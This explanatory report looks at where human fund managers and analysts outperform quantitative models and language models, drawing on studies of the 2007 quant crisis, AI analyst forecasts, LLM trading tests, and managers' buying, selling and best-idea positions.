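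Funds can also lose money without a crash, as systematic stock funds did steadily in June and July 2025. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* attributes the losses to a gradual, market-wide shift in sentiment against their portfolios, and considers it unlikely that a few "meme stocks" were the cause, as they were in the GameStop episode of 2021. People had no single announcement to react to, and the daily losses were too regular to look like an emergency.

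### August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, many systematic stock funds lost large sums while the overall market rose about 1.5%. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, concluded that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had been sold off quickly, probably because a lender demanded money or a firm with losses elsewhere decided to cut risk. Other funds had bet on and against the same shares, so they lost money too. Some then hit their loss limits and sold as well.

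The funds could not simply wait because they had borrowed. Take a fund with $100 of investors' money that has bought $400 of shares and sold short another $400, so its positions are eight times its capital. If it loses $25, it has $75 of capital and about $800 of positions, a ratio of nearly 11. To get back to eight, it has to close about $200 of positions, which pushes prices further against everyone holding the same positions.

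Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' actual trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losing shares and sells yesterday's winners. The weight on each of N shares is

weight = −(1/N) × (share's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

Buying stocks that fell the day before usually earns a small profit, because impatient sellers push prices too low and they soon recover. But when a large fund sells for days, those stocks keep falling. With positions at eight times capital, the simulated fund lost 4.64% on Tuesday, August 7, then 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, about 25% in all. On Friday it gained 23.67%.

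These returns make it possible to work out what cutting positions would have done, ignoring trading costs:

| Choice | Value on August 10 of $100 at the start of August 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep positions at 8 times capital | $92.60 |
| Close everything after August 7 | $95.40 |
| Halve the ratio to 4 after August 8 | $89.20 |
| Close everything after August 8 | $84.60 |
| Close everything after August 9 | $74.90 |

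Only the manager who sold after the first bad day did better than the one who held on. The longer a manager waited, the more tempting and costly it became to sell. Nobody knew on Thursday night that there would be a rebound on Friday, and a fund with the same positions but more borrowing might not have survived until then.

In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman recounts that Jim Simons, the founder of the systematic firm Renaissance Technologies, had the firm's Medallion fund cut its positions during the market turmoil of August 2007. Prices then recovered, and some of the staff complained that the cut had cost them profit. Goldman Sachs and outside investors instead put $3 billion into one of Goldman's systematic funds, which lowered the fund's borrowing relative to its capital without requiring it to sell.

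Some strategies did not recover in the rebound. In a 2011 follow-up, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five common measures for choosing shares and found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of 2007. In minute-by-minute data, they found signs of two bursts of selling, one on August 1 between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on August 6 from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m. From August 8, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew their money. The buy-the-losers strategy was profitable before and after that week, so its manager was right to hold on, but managers of slower strategies had a better case for cutting their positions.

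Khandani and Lo's 2007 paper describes the funds' systematic nature as incidental, because a forced sale of similar portfolios would have caused the losses however the managers had chosen them. The losses did not come from errors in the models' assessments of the companies. Managers needed to distinguish temporary selling pressure, which rewards holding on, from a lasting change in the market, which rewards getting out. One useful clue for an alert person was that prices were moving sharply against both the funds' long and short positions, with little news about the companies.

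### Selling that feeds on itself

Similar positions are a problem for any fund that has to sell quickly, but more so for systematic ones. In *Quantitative Investing and Market Instability*, Beggs, Brogaard and Hill-Kleespie studied US stock mutual funds that had to sell shares quickly to meet large withdrawals. Systematic funds' portfolios overlapped more than those of other funds, and the overlap in what they sold was more than twice as large. They were also more likely to sell shares that had recently fallen, so one fund's sales could prompt the next fund to sell.

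A simple sum shows how this multiplies losses. If every dollar that one fund sells causes other funds to sell f dollars, and those sales have the same effect in turn, total sales come to

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

With f = 0.2, the first dollar leads to $1.25 of sales. With f = 0.9, it leads to $10, which is eight times as much.

In the latest version of *Quantitative Investing and Market Instability*, from April 2025, William Beggs and Austin Hill-Kleespie estimate that a fire sale by systematic funds moves prices more than eight times as much as an equally large one by other funds. Swedroe, in a post with the same title, reports that the affected shares take one to three months longer to recover. The exact multiple is doubtful, because Beggs and colleagues put it at more than five in a 2019 draft and the sample had only 95 systematic funds in 2008 and 116 in 2015. But every draft has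 found that fire sales by systematic funds move prices more.

Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* argues that the danger comes from the total size of similar positions relative to how easily the market can absorb them, and that the word "quant" distracts from this. Acadian is a systematic manager, so it has an interest in this view, but the evidence partly supports it, since some systematic strategies have more in common with discretionary stock picking than with one another.

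How investors withdraw their money also matters. *Same Dollar, Different Impact* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared mutual funds with single-client separate accounts run by the same managers under the same strategy. Withdrawals from the mutual funds moved prices, but withdrawals from the separate accounts had essentially no effect. One reason is that institutions often hire specialists, called transition managers, to move their portfolios in ways that disturb prices less. People and computers do this work together, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the market.

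Rules can also cut risk. Many systematic funds size their positions by dividing their target volatility by recent volatility. A fund with a 10% target puts half its money in a market with 20% volatility, and a quarter if volatility rises to 40%. The rule lets funds cut positions within days and without panic, but only after prices have started to swing, and all the funds that use it sell at the same time.

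Managers sometimes act earlier than models. *Peer fragility, liquidity preferences, and the propagation of financial shocks* (Rzeźnik and Sand, 2025) examines US active stock funds that held the same shares as funds at risk of heavy withdrawals. During market stress, their managers shifted toward shares that were easier to sell, even though their own investors were not withdrawing more money. They appear to have anticipated trouble at other funds, which a rule based only on recent volatility would not detect. This is the strongest evidence that people cut risk well, but the study does not separate discretionary funds from systematic ones. A model that tracked other funds' published holdings might also learn to do the same.

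## What information do people still read better than models?

Stock analysts have forecast better than models for companies in financial distress and for companies that are hard to value from their accounts, such as those whose main assets are research or brands. Models have forecast better where public information is plentiful. A model that used both public data and analysts' forecasts did better than either alone. Part of the analysts' edge probably came from text, which older models could use only crudely. Language models extract more from text, but the small ones tested against analysts still forecast earnings less accurately than the typical analyst.

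### An AI analyst against human ones

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers built a model, the "AI analyst", to forecast share prices and compared it with human analysts' target prices, which are share price forecasts, usually for 12 months ahead. They preferred target prices to earnings forecasts because managers have some control over reported earnings and like to meet analysts' forecasts.

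The model used only public information. Its inputs covered each company's past share prices, earnings and accounts, the competition in its industry, and economy-wide figures such as interest rates and the oil price. They also included text from company disclosures, news and social media, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine*. The inputs excluded the analysts' forecasts, so that the model would compete with the analysts instead of correcting them.

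Cao and colleagues retrained the model as time passed, to imitate what an analyst could have known. In their January 2022 draft, they trained the model for each year on the previous three years. If those included a year when the stock market fell, training started three years before the fall, so that the data covered a full business cycle. For forecasts made in 2010, the window would have been 2007 to 2009, but because the market fell in 2008, it started in 2005.

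How often analysts beat a model depended heavily on the method it used. In the same draft, analysts beat a simple linear model 75.6% of the time but beat the final model only 44.1% of the time. The final model combined two methods based on decision trees with a neural network for data that unfold over time. That test covered about 820,000 target prices from 2001 to 2018.

In the published version, the model beat 54.5% of the analysts' forecasts over the same years, according to Alpha Architect. The figure was 53.7% in Cao and colleagues' first draft, from May 2021, whose data ended in 2016, and 55.9% in the 2022 draft. These changes of one or two points are large relative to the model's 4.5-point lead over 50%.

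Two features of the method may make the model look better than it is. The researchers kept improving it until it beat the analysts, so they partly chose it for its success in the years they tested. The training rule in the 2022 draft also seems to allow the use of prices from after the forecast date. Nobody can score a target price from December 2009 until December 2010, but the rule would include it in the training data for forecasts made in January 2010. Unless the researchers removed such cases, the model had information that no analyst had. This kind of look-ahead bias explained the trading profits in van Binsbergen and colleagues' study of earnings forecasts, so it is a reason to doubt IR Impact's report that investors could have earned 8% to 14% a year, after adjusting for risk, by siding with the AI analyst against the human ones.

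Much of the model's lead came from the analysts' predictable optimism. In the 2022 draft, the median target price was 8% too high. When a second model's prediction of each analyst's error was subtracted from the forecast, analysts won 48.2% of the comparisons instead of 44.2%, which closed 69% of the gap to an even contest. The roughly 7% of analysts who had been in the more accurate half of their profession in each of the past five years won 49.9% of the time without this correction.

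### Where analysts won and where the model won

People did better when a forecast depended on institutional knowledge, meaning familiarity with how a particular company and industry work. The published article gives as examples companies in financial distress and companies with many intangible assets, such as patents, software and brands. Analysts also did better with small companies, companies whose shares seldom trade, and companies whose rivals were changing their products quickly. The model did better when information was transparent but there was a lot of it. In the 2022 draft, the authors measured this volume by the number of 8-K reports, in which US companies announce major events such as a merger.

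Accounting rules explain why people would have an advantage over models in judging companies with intangible assets. In the US, a company generally records spending on its own research as an expense rather than an asset, so a drug developer with one promising compound may show years of losses and few assets. A model that relies on accounting data has little basis for telling this developer from a failing company, but an analyst who follows the field can judge whether the compound is likely to work.

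The analysts' edge with distressed companies has at least two other possible explanations. One, which the authors give in IR Impact, is that companies rarely come close to bankruptcy, so the model had few examples to learn from. Another is that the analysts had fresher information. In the 2022 draft, the model's share prices came from the end of the previous month and most of its other data from quarterly reports, whereas an analyst could use that morning's price and news. A few weeks' delay matters much more for a company whose share price has just halved than for a stable one. Some of the analysts' apparent skill at reading distress may therefore come from having newer data.

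Analysts also gained ground over time, winning 25.9% of the comparisons in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010, although the share fluctuated from year to year. To see whether better tools were responsible, Cao and colleagues studied what happened after data firms began selling satellite images of retailers' parking lots, which indicate how many customers a shop has. Analysts who covered those retailers improved relative to the model, but the improvement was significant only for those whose employers had been hiring AI specialists. This part of the human advantage came from people using machines to process new data.

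### Why the analysts' forecasts still helped the model

Cao and colleagues also built a "Man + Machine" model by adding the analysts' forecasts to the original inputs. Its results measure whether those forecasts contained useful information that the original model lacked. They do not measure human review, because no person checked or changed the combined model's output. In the published version, the combined model beat 54.8% of the original model's forecasts, according to Alpha Architect, and 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, according to IR Impact.

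A less accurate forecaster can still improve a better one if the two make different mistakes. Let A and B be the average squared errors of two unbiased forecasts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The best weighted average of the two has an error of

(1 − ρ²)AB / (A + B − 2ρ√(AB))

Suppose the model's mean squared error is 1.0 and the analyst's is 1.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average of their forecasts has an error of 0.81, which is 19% lower than the model's. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging gives almost no improvement. The analyst's contribution therefore depends more on how much their mistakes differ from the model's than on which of the two is more accurate.

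This helps to explain a finding in the 2022 draft. The model beat analysts more often when a company published a lot, but analysts' forecasts added as much to the combined model there as elsewhere. They added the most at companies with many intangible assets, rarely traded shares or heavy debts. Analysts at large brokers beat the model more often than those at small ones, but added no more to the combined model. Some of the large brokers' advantage probably came from data processing that the model already did.

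The combination also reduced extreme errors, which Cao and colleagues define as errors larger than 90% of those analysts made on the same company over the previous three years. According to Alpha Architect, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the original model's. The more detailed figures in the 2022 draft, where the two percentages were 76.3% and 32.2%, show that the gain was smaller than Alpha Architect's percentages suggest.

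| Forecaster | Forecasts with an extreme error |
|---|---|
| Analysts | 10.8% |
| Original model | 12.4% |
| Both on the same forecast | 2.5% |
| Combined model (calculated from the draft) | about 10% |

The original model and the analysts seldom made extreme errors in the same cases. The analysts made extreme errors in 10.8 of every hundred cases, and the original model "avoided" 8.3 of these, or 77%, without their help. That is slightly more than the combined model avoided. The last row adds the extreme errors that the combined model failed to avoid to the few that it created. On these figures, the combined model made about a fifth fewer extreme errors than the original model and slightly fewer than the analysts. With the published percentages and the same starting rates, its extreme-error rate would be nearer 9%.

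### Private access or better judgment?

Cao and colleagues attribute the analysts' contribution to soft information. That term covers both private access, such as hearing from a supplier that a company has stopped paying its bills, and judgment, such as concluding from a public filing that the company cannot refinance its debt. Only judgment would help someone reviewing a model's decision using the same documents as the model.

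Since 2000, a US rule called Regulation FD has generally barred companies from giving important information to selected investors or analysts before making it public. The analysts' edge in Cao and colleagues' study comes entirely from the period after the rule took effect, so leaks from managers probably do not explain all of it. But analysts are still allowed to visit factories, talk to customers and meet managers, and a remark that is trivial by itself can be useful when combined with what they already know.

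Other evidence suggests that analysts also interpret public facts well. Lv (2024) used language models to turn the text of analysts' reports into numbers and measured which parts contained valuable information. The most valuable parts interpreted companies' income statements, and the reports were most valuable in the week after an earnings announcement. The key facts are public by then, so much of the value seems to come from explaining them. The timing is not conclusive evidence, because analysts may also talk to managers most around earnings announcements.

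In a preliminary draft, Ye found that human analysts gain more than algorithms when the available information improves. This suggests that analysts have some advantage besides access to private information. If they didn't, better public information should help the algorithms at least as much.

Cao and colleagues' results cannot separate the two advantages, because both are likely to be strongest at small, obscure companies. These companies get less attention from other investors, so a visit is worth more, and they publish less that a model can use. A direct test would give a model the full text of filings, earnings calls and news, and measure how much of the analysts' lead at these companies remained. Any lead that disappeared would have come from reading public text, and whatever remained could come from private access or better judgment.

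### Public numbers that fund managers left unused

If fund managers used public information well, a model restricted to that information would struggle to improve their portfolios. Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and two co-authors tested this on about 3,300 actively managed US stock funds from 1990 to 2020. They first trained their model on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 public variables that ranged from Treasury rates to measures of the tone of earnings calls (Walsh, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, 2025). The model is a random forest, and they retrained it every year on all the data up to that point (CXO Advisory, *“Hire” an AI Analyst?*, 2025).

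Each quarter, the model sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. It replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares from better groups and moved money from the very weakest into an index fund, while keeping the fund's risk and number of shares about the same. At the end of the quarter, the researchers reset the portfolio to what the manager actually held. The model changed about half of the average portfolio each quarter.

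The managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The model's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and the model beat 93% of the managers. The researchers distrusted the result and spent a year looking for mistakes but found none.

The gains are probably larger than investors could expect in practice. Leo Breiman introduced the random forest in its standard form in 2001, so no manager in the 1990s could have used it. The researchers also chose their 170 variables with the help of decades of later research, which gives the model some of the hindsight that inflates backtest results. The estimate also depends on the assumed cost of replacing half a portfolio every quarter. As Noh points out, much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the same tool.

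The model used mostly simple numbers, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares, and its edge came from combining them in complex ways. The study therefore shows that managers missed patterns in public numbers. It is weaker evidence of how well they judge people, products or written text.

In one of the researchers' checks, the model did as well when it built its own portfolio with few constraints as when it started from the managers' holdings. The managers' choices of shares seem to have given it no useful information, whereas analysts' forecasts did improve Cao and colleagues' model. The reason may be that holdings reflect a person's views less directly than target prices do, since a manager may keep a share to stay close to a benchmark or to avoid trading costs.

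### What language models get from company text

Cao and colleagues' model could use text only after the researchers had reduced it to scores. In the 2022 draft, they counted positive and negative words in company filings, using Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald's word lists for finance, and used a neural network to score managers' tone about future performance. They measured the contribution of each group of inputs by removing each group in turn and counting how often the full model beat the reduced one. Text accounted for 10.4% of the total contribution, compared with 23.7% for past earnings.

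A language model gets considerably more from the same kind of document. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* compares 13 language models on 45,964 quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024, using the section where managers discuss their results. Each model scored filings for their likely effect on the share price. The researchers measured how closely the ranking by score correlated with the ranking by actual return.

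| Method | Rank correlation with the return when the filing came out |
|---|---|
| Positive minus negative words | 0.019 |
| Change in that measure since the last quarter | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B, text only | 0.071 |
| Qwen3-32B, text without names and dates | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, text plus the company's financial rankings | 0.076 |

Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, had a correlation about three times as high as the word counts. Removing names and dates lowered the correlation only slightly, so the model was probably not just recalling what had happened to each company. Every figure in the table is still small, and Qwen3-32B's correlation using text alone fell to 0.026 on the following trading day. A model that matches the market's reaction to a document captures much of what investors saw in it, but not necessarily anything they missed.

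In the same study, even the strongest models usually forecast earnings less accurately than the median analyst. The models had an advantage because they received the filing and a summary of the analysts' forecasts, while the analysts had made their forecasts before the filing appeared. A model that ignored the filing and repeated the average forecast would probably have been more accurate than the median analyst about half the time.

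The researchers also told the models to start from the analysts' average and make a single adjustment. This raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but made the forecasts less accurate on average. Only one of the 13 models, Llama-Fin-8B, then beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5%. Unlike these language models, the statistical models in the research on forecast horizons were trained on analysts' past mistakes, and they corrected analysts' forecasts more successfully.

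The models in this comparison had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results show the minimum that language models can do. They suggest that some of the analysts' edge in 2001–2018 existed because earlier models handled text crudely, and that this part of the edge has shrunk. They also suggest that analysts still know or infer things about next quarter's earnings that a small model cannot get from one filing.

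### Language models in live trading

Live tests avoid the risk that a model's training data include the outcomes. But most have been too short to reveal skill, and none of those below gave people and models the same task.

In the Alpha Arena contest, the firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. The models received only market data and no news, according to Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, so the contest did not test reading. It lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, and ended on November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Nof1 warned that the early results might be luck.

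HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a six-week currency trading test of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and several other models. Qwen gained nearly 10% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Those were the best result and the largest loss, but in another contest Qwen finished first and DeepSeek second. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a live test that included US stocks, found that high scores on ordinary AI benchmarks did not carry over to trading.

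Two longer tests address reading more directly. In one, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four chatbots for Spain's securities regulator from April 2025 to January 2026. On the first trading day of each month, each chatbot scored the 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index. The researchers simulated buying the five with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest. They used each chatbot in three ways: with a simple question, with detailed instructions that set out 12 financial measures and fixed weights, and with the same instructions plus a person who checked and corrected the answers.

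| Average monthly return above the index | Simple question | Detailed instructions | Instructions plus human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Share of up-or-down calls that were right | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Detailed instructions added 1.9 points a month, and human correction added another 0.8. The benefit of correction is uncertain. If a chatbot's corrected and uncorrected portfolios had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap between them over ten months would be about 0.85 points, as large as the gap itself. The corrected answers were also slightly less accurate at predicting whether shares would rise or fall. Corrections sometimes took longer than the first trading day, so reviewers might have seen prices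 that the rules told them to ignore. A market index is also an imprecise benchmark for a portfolio that bets on some shares rising and others falling.

The people in this test mostly fixed factual and arithmetic mistakes. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish travel firm Amadeus IT. Others combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, added debts in dollars to a market value in euros, or treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign. When told of an error, a model sometimes acknowledged it but kept using the wrong figure. Catching these mistakes requires care and some financial training but no soft information, and ordinary software could catch many of them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report that such errors became less common during the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026. They also found that giving the chatbots official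 company filings made their forecasts more accurate.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) let a language model search the web every trading day from April 2025 and rate each of about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5. By January 2026, the 20 highest-rated shares had gained about 50%, while the Russell 1000 index of the same companies had gained 26%. After adjustment for six factors, their daily alpha was 0.18%, which is 2.46 standard errors from zero. The advantage shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more shares, so the result depends partly on the choice of 20, and nine months is a short record.

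The model did not identify losers, as its lowest-rated shares did about as well as the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news gives a clear and consistent signal, while companies disguise bad news and social media surround it with noise. If so, the model's weakness is close to a strength of the analysts studied by Cao and colleagues, who did better than a model on companies in financial distress. The match is only suggestive, because a share can do badly without its company being near bankruptcy, and Chen and Pu did not test whether people would have picked the losers better.

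## Which of a fund manager's own trades add value?

Professional managers' purchases have added value, but their sales have done worse than selling a holding at random would have. Managers have done best with the few shares they bet on most heavily, and funds whose trades a model could not predict have earned slightly more than funds with predictable trades. All of these signs can be seen before the outcome is known, but each improves the odds of a good decision only a little.

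A fund's return reflects hundreds of good and bad decisions, as well as the effects of its style, fees and risk. Researchers can remove most of those other effects by using records of the fund's holdings and trades to compare the same manager's decisions with each other.

### Predicting a manager's next trade

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tested how much of a manager's trading a model could predict from past behavior. Their data covered up to 100 of the largest positions in each of 1,706 actively managed US stock mutual funds from 1990 to 2023. The model predicted whether a fund would buy, sell or hold each position in the next quarter, with any change of less than 1% in the number of shares counted as a hold.

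The model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network designed for sequences. It reads eight quarters of data in order and updates a running memory at each one:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The network learns how to set f and i, which lie between 0 and 1. It can therefore retain a lasting habit, such as trimming shares that have risen, and discard a one-off event. It learns from the fund's returns and investor flows, each company's size and valuation, interest rates, the trading of similar funds and the history of the position. Cohen and colleagues trained the model on five years of a fund's data, tested it on the next two, then moved both periods forward by a quarter and repeated this.

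A manager who rarely trades is easy to predict, so the model's benchmark was a naive rule that always predicts the fund's most common action in the training period. The model was right 71% of the time and the rule 52%, so the model made about 40% fewer errors. The model was right less than half the time for 11% of managers, compared with 44% for the rule.

The 71% figure covers holds as well as trades. If managers left 52% of positions unchanged, a model that got 95% of those right and only 45% of the buys and sales right would also score 71%. The figure also counts only shares that the fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters, so it leaves out first-time purchases, which may depend most on a manager's research.

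### Which trades resist prediction

The model was least accurate for a fund's largest positions. It was also less accurate for growth companies, companies that spend heavily on research, and companies whose earnings had surprised analysts. It was more accurate for companies with low valuations and those that return a lot of cash to shareholders. A typical difference in valuation (one standard deviation) affected accuracy five or six times as much as a typical difference in research spending, so heavy research spending is only a weak sign that a trade will be hard to predict.

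Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, while those with long tenures or several funds to run were easier to predict. Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers with many responsibilities have to standardize their decisions.

Economists who study automation distinguish routine tasks, which computers can take over, from non-routine ones, which call for judgment. Cohen and colleagues apply this distinction to trading and define a routine trade as one that their model can predict. In their theory, a fund's alpha is

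α = A × [aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is routine work, N is non-routine work, a is the weight on routine work, A is overall productivity, and ρ sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Investors at first see only the total, R + N, so an unskilled manager can look busy by making many cheap routine trades. Once a model can predict R, investors subtract it and reward only N. Skilled managers, who find non-routine work easier, then do more of it and stand out.

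Subtracting the predictable trades is the weak step, because it leaves N plus anything the manager did by accident, on impulse or at random, and the theory has no term for these. A manager who traded at random would therefore look highly non-routine.

### Do unpredictable trades earn more?

Cohen and colleagues measured this for funds, for shares and for holdings within a fund. For funds and shares, the table compares the least and most predictable fifths. For holdings, it compares those where the model was wrong about the manager's action with those where it was right.

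| Comparison | Harder to predict | Easier to predict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds, return relative to similar funds over four quarters | 0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 points |
| Shares, return in the next quarter, per year | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 points |
| Holdings within a fund, return per year | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 points |

The gap between funds is 3.05 standard errors from zero and barely changes after adjusting for factors, but it is smaller than the average fund's annual expenses of 1.26%. The least predictable managers beat similar funds by 0.36%, but they probably still trailed an index fund if the average fund trails the factors by more than 1% a year after fees, as Miguel and Chen found. Funds needed at least seven years of data to enter the sample, which could make unpredictable managers look better than they are if more of them fail early.

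The gap between the least and most predictable shares is 5.74 standard errors from zero, but neither group's alpha is clearly different from zero. After adjustment for five factors, the alpha was 1.75% a year for the least predictable shares and −2.11% for the most predictable, each within one standard error of zero. The comparison also leaves out trading costs.

The gap within funds is reported at an even larger 12.41 standard errors, which is much too high. The calculation appears to treat each fund in each quarter as separate evidence, although funds own many of the same shares. By this method, the average return of the harder-to-predict holdings is 62 standard errors above zero, while a similar return in the comparison of shares is only about four.

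The comparisons of shares and holdings also ignore whether the manager bought or sold. If a manager unexpectedly sells a share that then rises 20%, the sale was a mistake, but the gain still raises the return of the harder-to-predict group. These two comparisons therefore show that shares do well when managers' behavior toward them is hard to predict, but not that the unpredictable trades were good. Lauren Cohen went further, telling a reporter that the non-routine trades are "where genuine alpha lives" (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Only the gap between funds measures what managers earned for investors.

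### Reuter's objections

Jonathan Reuter, a finance professor at Boston College, criticized an earlier draft of *Mimicking Finance* at a research conference (*Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, 2025). He first objected that predicting a trade's direction is not the same as predicting its size or timing. A manager who adds 1% to a position and one who doubles it both count as buying, so a portfolio that copied only the directions could earn a very different return from the manager's. The February 2026 version still predicts only direction.

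Reuter also suspected that investor flows might explain the results. A manager facing large withdrawals has to sell something, whatever their view of the shares. If such funds trade more predictably and earn less, the predictability would be a by-product of the withdrawals. In the 2026 paper, larger inflows instead go with less predictable trading, which counts against this explanation. But the paper's return tests do not control for flows, so they do not rule out other ways in which flows could matter.

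His most basic doubt was whether unpredictable trades reflect more effort or skill. He asked whether the performance gap would survive a comparison of alphas, and it does. The 2026 paper also controls for Active Share, the fraction of a portfolio that differs from its benchmark, and the link between predictability and performance remains, though it is weak. A fund whose trades were one standard deviation (14 percentage points) easier to predict earned about 0.14 points less over four quarters. The paper does not include another test he proposed, which would compare a fund's actual return with what it would have earned without trading. It also does not separate skill from other traits that make a manager hard to predict.

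### Buying well and selling badly

*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) used better data for judging individual trades. It covered the daily holdings and trades of 783 institutional stock portfolios from 2000 to 2016, averaging about $573 million each, with 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. Only 22 of the portfolios were systematic, so the results mostly reflect human decisions.

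The researchers compared each trade with a choice that required no skill. Instead of selling the share they chose, the manager could have sold another holding at random to raise the same amount. Instead of buying the chosen share, they could have added to a random holding. On average, a random choice earns the average return of the holdings, so:

value of a purchase = return of the share bought − average return of the holdings

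value of a sale = average return of the holdings − return of the share sold

The right benchmark for a sale is the rest of the portfolio rather than the market index, because these managers hold little cash and generally cannot borrow, so they have to fund purchases by selling other holdings. If a manager sells a share that gains 9% over the next year while the rest of the portfolio gains 8%, the sale loses one percentage point, even if the index rises by 12%.

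The table shows the average value of a trade, in percentage points, after adjusting for factors.

| Time after the trade | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 90 days | 0.58 | −0.21 |
| 180 days | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| 270 days | 0.98 | −0.69 |
| One year | 1.16 | −0.80 |

Both one-year figures are at least four standard errors from zero. A fund that sold half of its portfolio each year would lose about 0.4 percentage points of return a year by choosing its sales this badly. It could avoid the loss with a simple rule, such as selling an equal slice of every holding.

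The loss on sales is a more robust result than the gain on purchases. Leaving out the smallest 5% of shares reduced the one-year gain from buying to 0.46 points, but the loss from selling was 0.86. Costs and constraints do not seem to explain the poor sales. The managers mostly invested for tax-exempt clients such as pension funds, and they seldom had to sell to meet withdrawals. Leaving out the first week after each trade, when a large order might have distorted the price, made little difference.

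These managers are not typical, since they beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year on average. Co-author Rick Di Mascio works for Inalytics, which supplied the data and sells analysis of managers' trades, so he has an interest in showing that such analysis finds costly mistakes.

### Why the sales were worse

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that managers give most of their attention to finding new investments. One manager told them, "Selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." The researchers argue that when managers need cash, they first notice the holdings with the most extreme recent returns, then sell whichever of these they care about least.

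Managers were over 50% more likely to sell the shares with the best or worst recent returns in their portfolio than those in the middle. Recent returns had almost no effect on what they bought. Much of the loss from selling came from positions that were small relative to the benchmark, which the researchers interpret as ideas managers had started to develop and then neglected. Sales of the positions managers believed in most did not lose value.

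Managers sold better when something drew their attention to a holding. Sales made on the day a company announced earnings did 1.54 points better over the next year than other sales, though the estimate is just under two standard errors from zero. Purchases were no better on those days. Earnings announcements also bring new information, which may explain part of the difference, but new information alone should have improved purchases too.

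A manager's sales lost almost 1.8 points a year in periods when the manager sold the most extreme performers most often, but lost nothing in periods when the manager did so least often. The largest fifth of sales, which managers probably think about most carefully, did not lose value over longer horizons either. These results suggest that managers can sell well but often don't try to.

Managers may not have corrected the habit because standard performance reports show bad purchases more clearly than bad sales. One manager described deleting a company from the research list after selling its shares.

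### Best ideas

The size of a position is a sign of how much thought and confidence the manager put into it. *Best Ideas* (Antón, Cohen and Polk, 2021; earlier draft by Cohen, Polk and Silli, 2010) uses position size to identify the holding each manager believed in most.

The method assumes that managers balance expected return against risk. They will hold less of a volatile share than of a steady one with the same expected return, so a large position in a volatile share implies strong confidence. A share's tilt is its weight in the fund minus its weight in the market. The appraisal ratio that the manager expects from the share is then

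implied ratio = k × tilt × σ

where σ is the share's unexplained volatility. The constant k reflects the manager's dislike of risk and does not affect the ranking. A tilt of 5% in a share with σ of 20% scores 1.0, while a tilt of 4% in a share with σ of 40% scores 1.6, so the second share is the better idea in the manager's view. The method uses only the fund's holdings and past volatility, so it identifies the best idea before the outcome.

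Antón and colleagues applied this to US stock funds from 1983 to 2018 and concentrated on the 25% with the boldest positions. The funds' best ideas beat the market and the managers' other holdings by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points a year, depending on the benchmark. Adjusted for six factors, the best ideas' alpha was 0.37% a month, compared with 0.06% for the funds' whole portfolios. Ideas that managers ranked lower generally had lower returns. The top five ideas each had an alpha distinguishable from zero, and ideas six to ten did worse than any of them. The researchers found a similar pattern in hedge funds, which they had not examined when they developed the method.

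The advantage of managers' best ideas was significant in economic expansions but not in recessions, and there is some evidence that it shrank over time. Best ideas did better by 0.59 points a month in shares that are costly to trade than in shares that are cheap to trade, so an investor copying them would lose part of the gain to trading costs.

Antón and colleagues conclude that managers should hold fewer stocks and bet more on their best ideas. Managers have an incentive to diversify, because a broader portfolio is less volatile and can take in more money, which brings in more fees. An investor who owns several funds does not need each one to be diversified.

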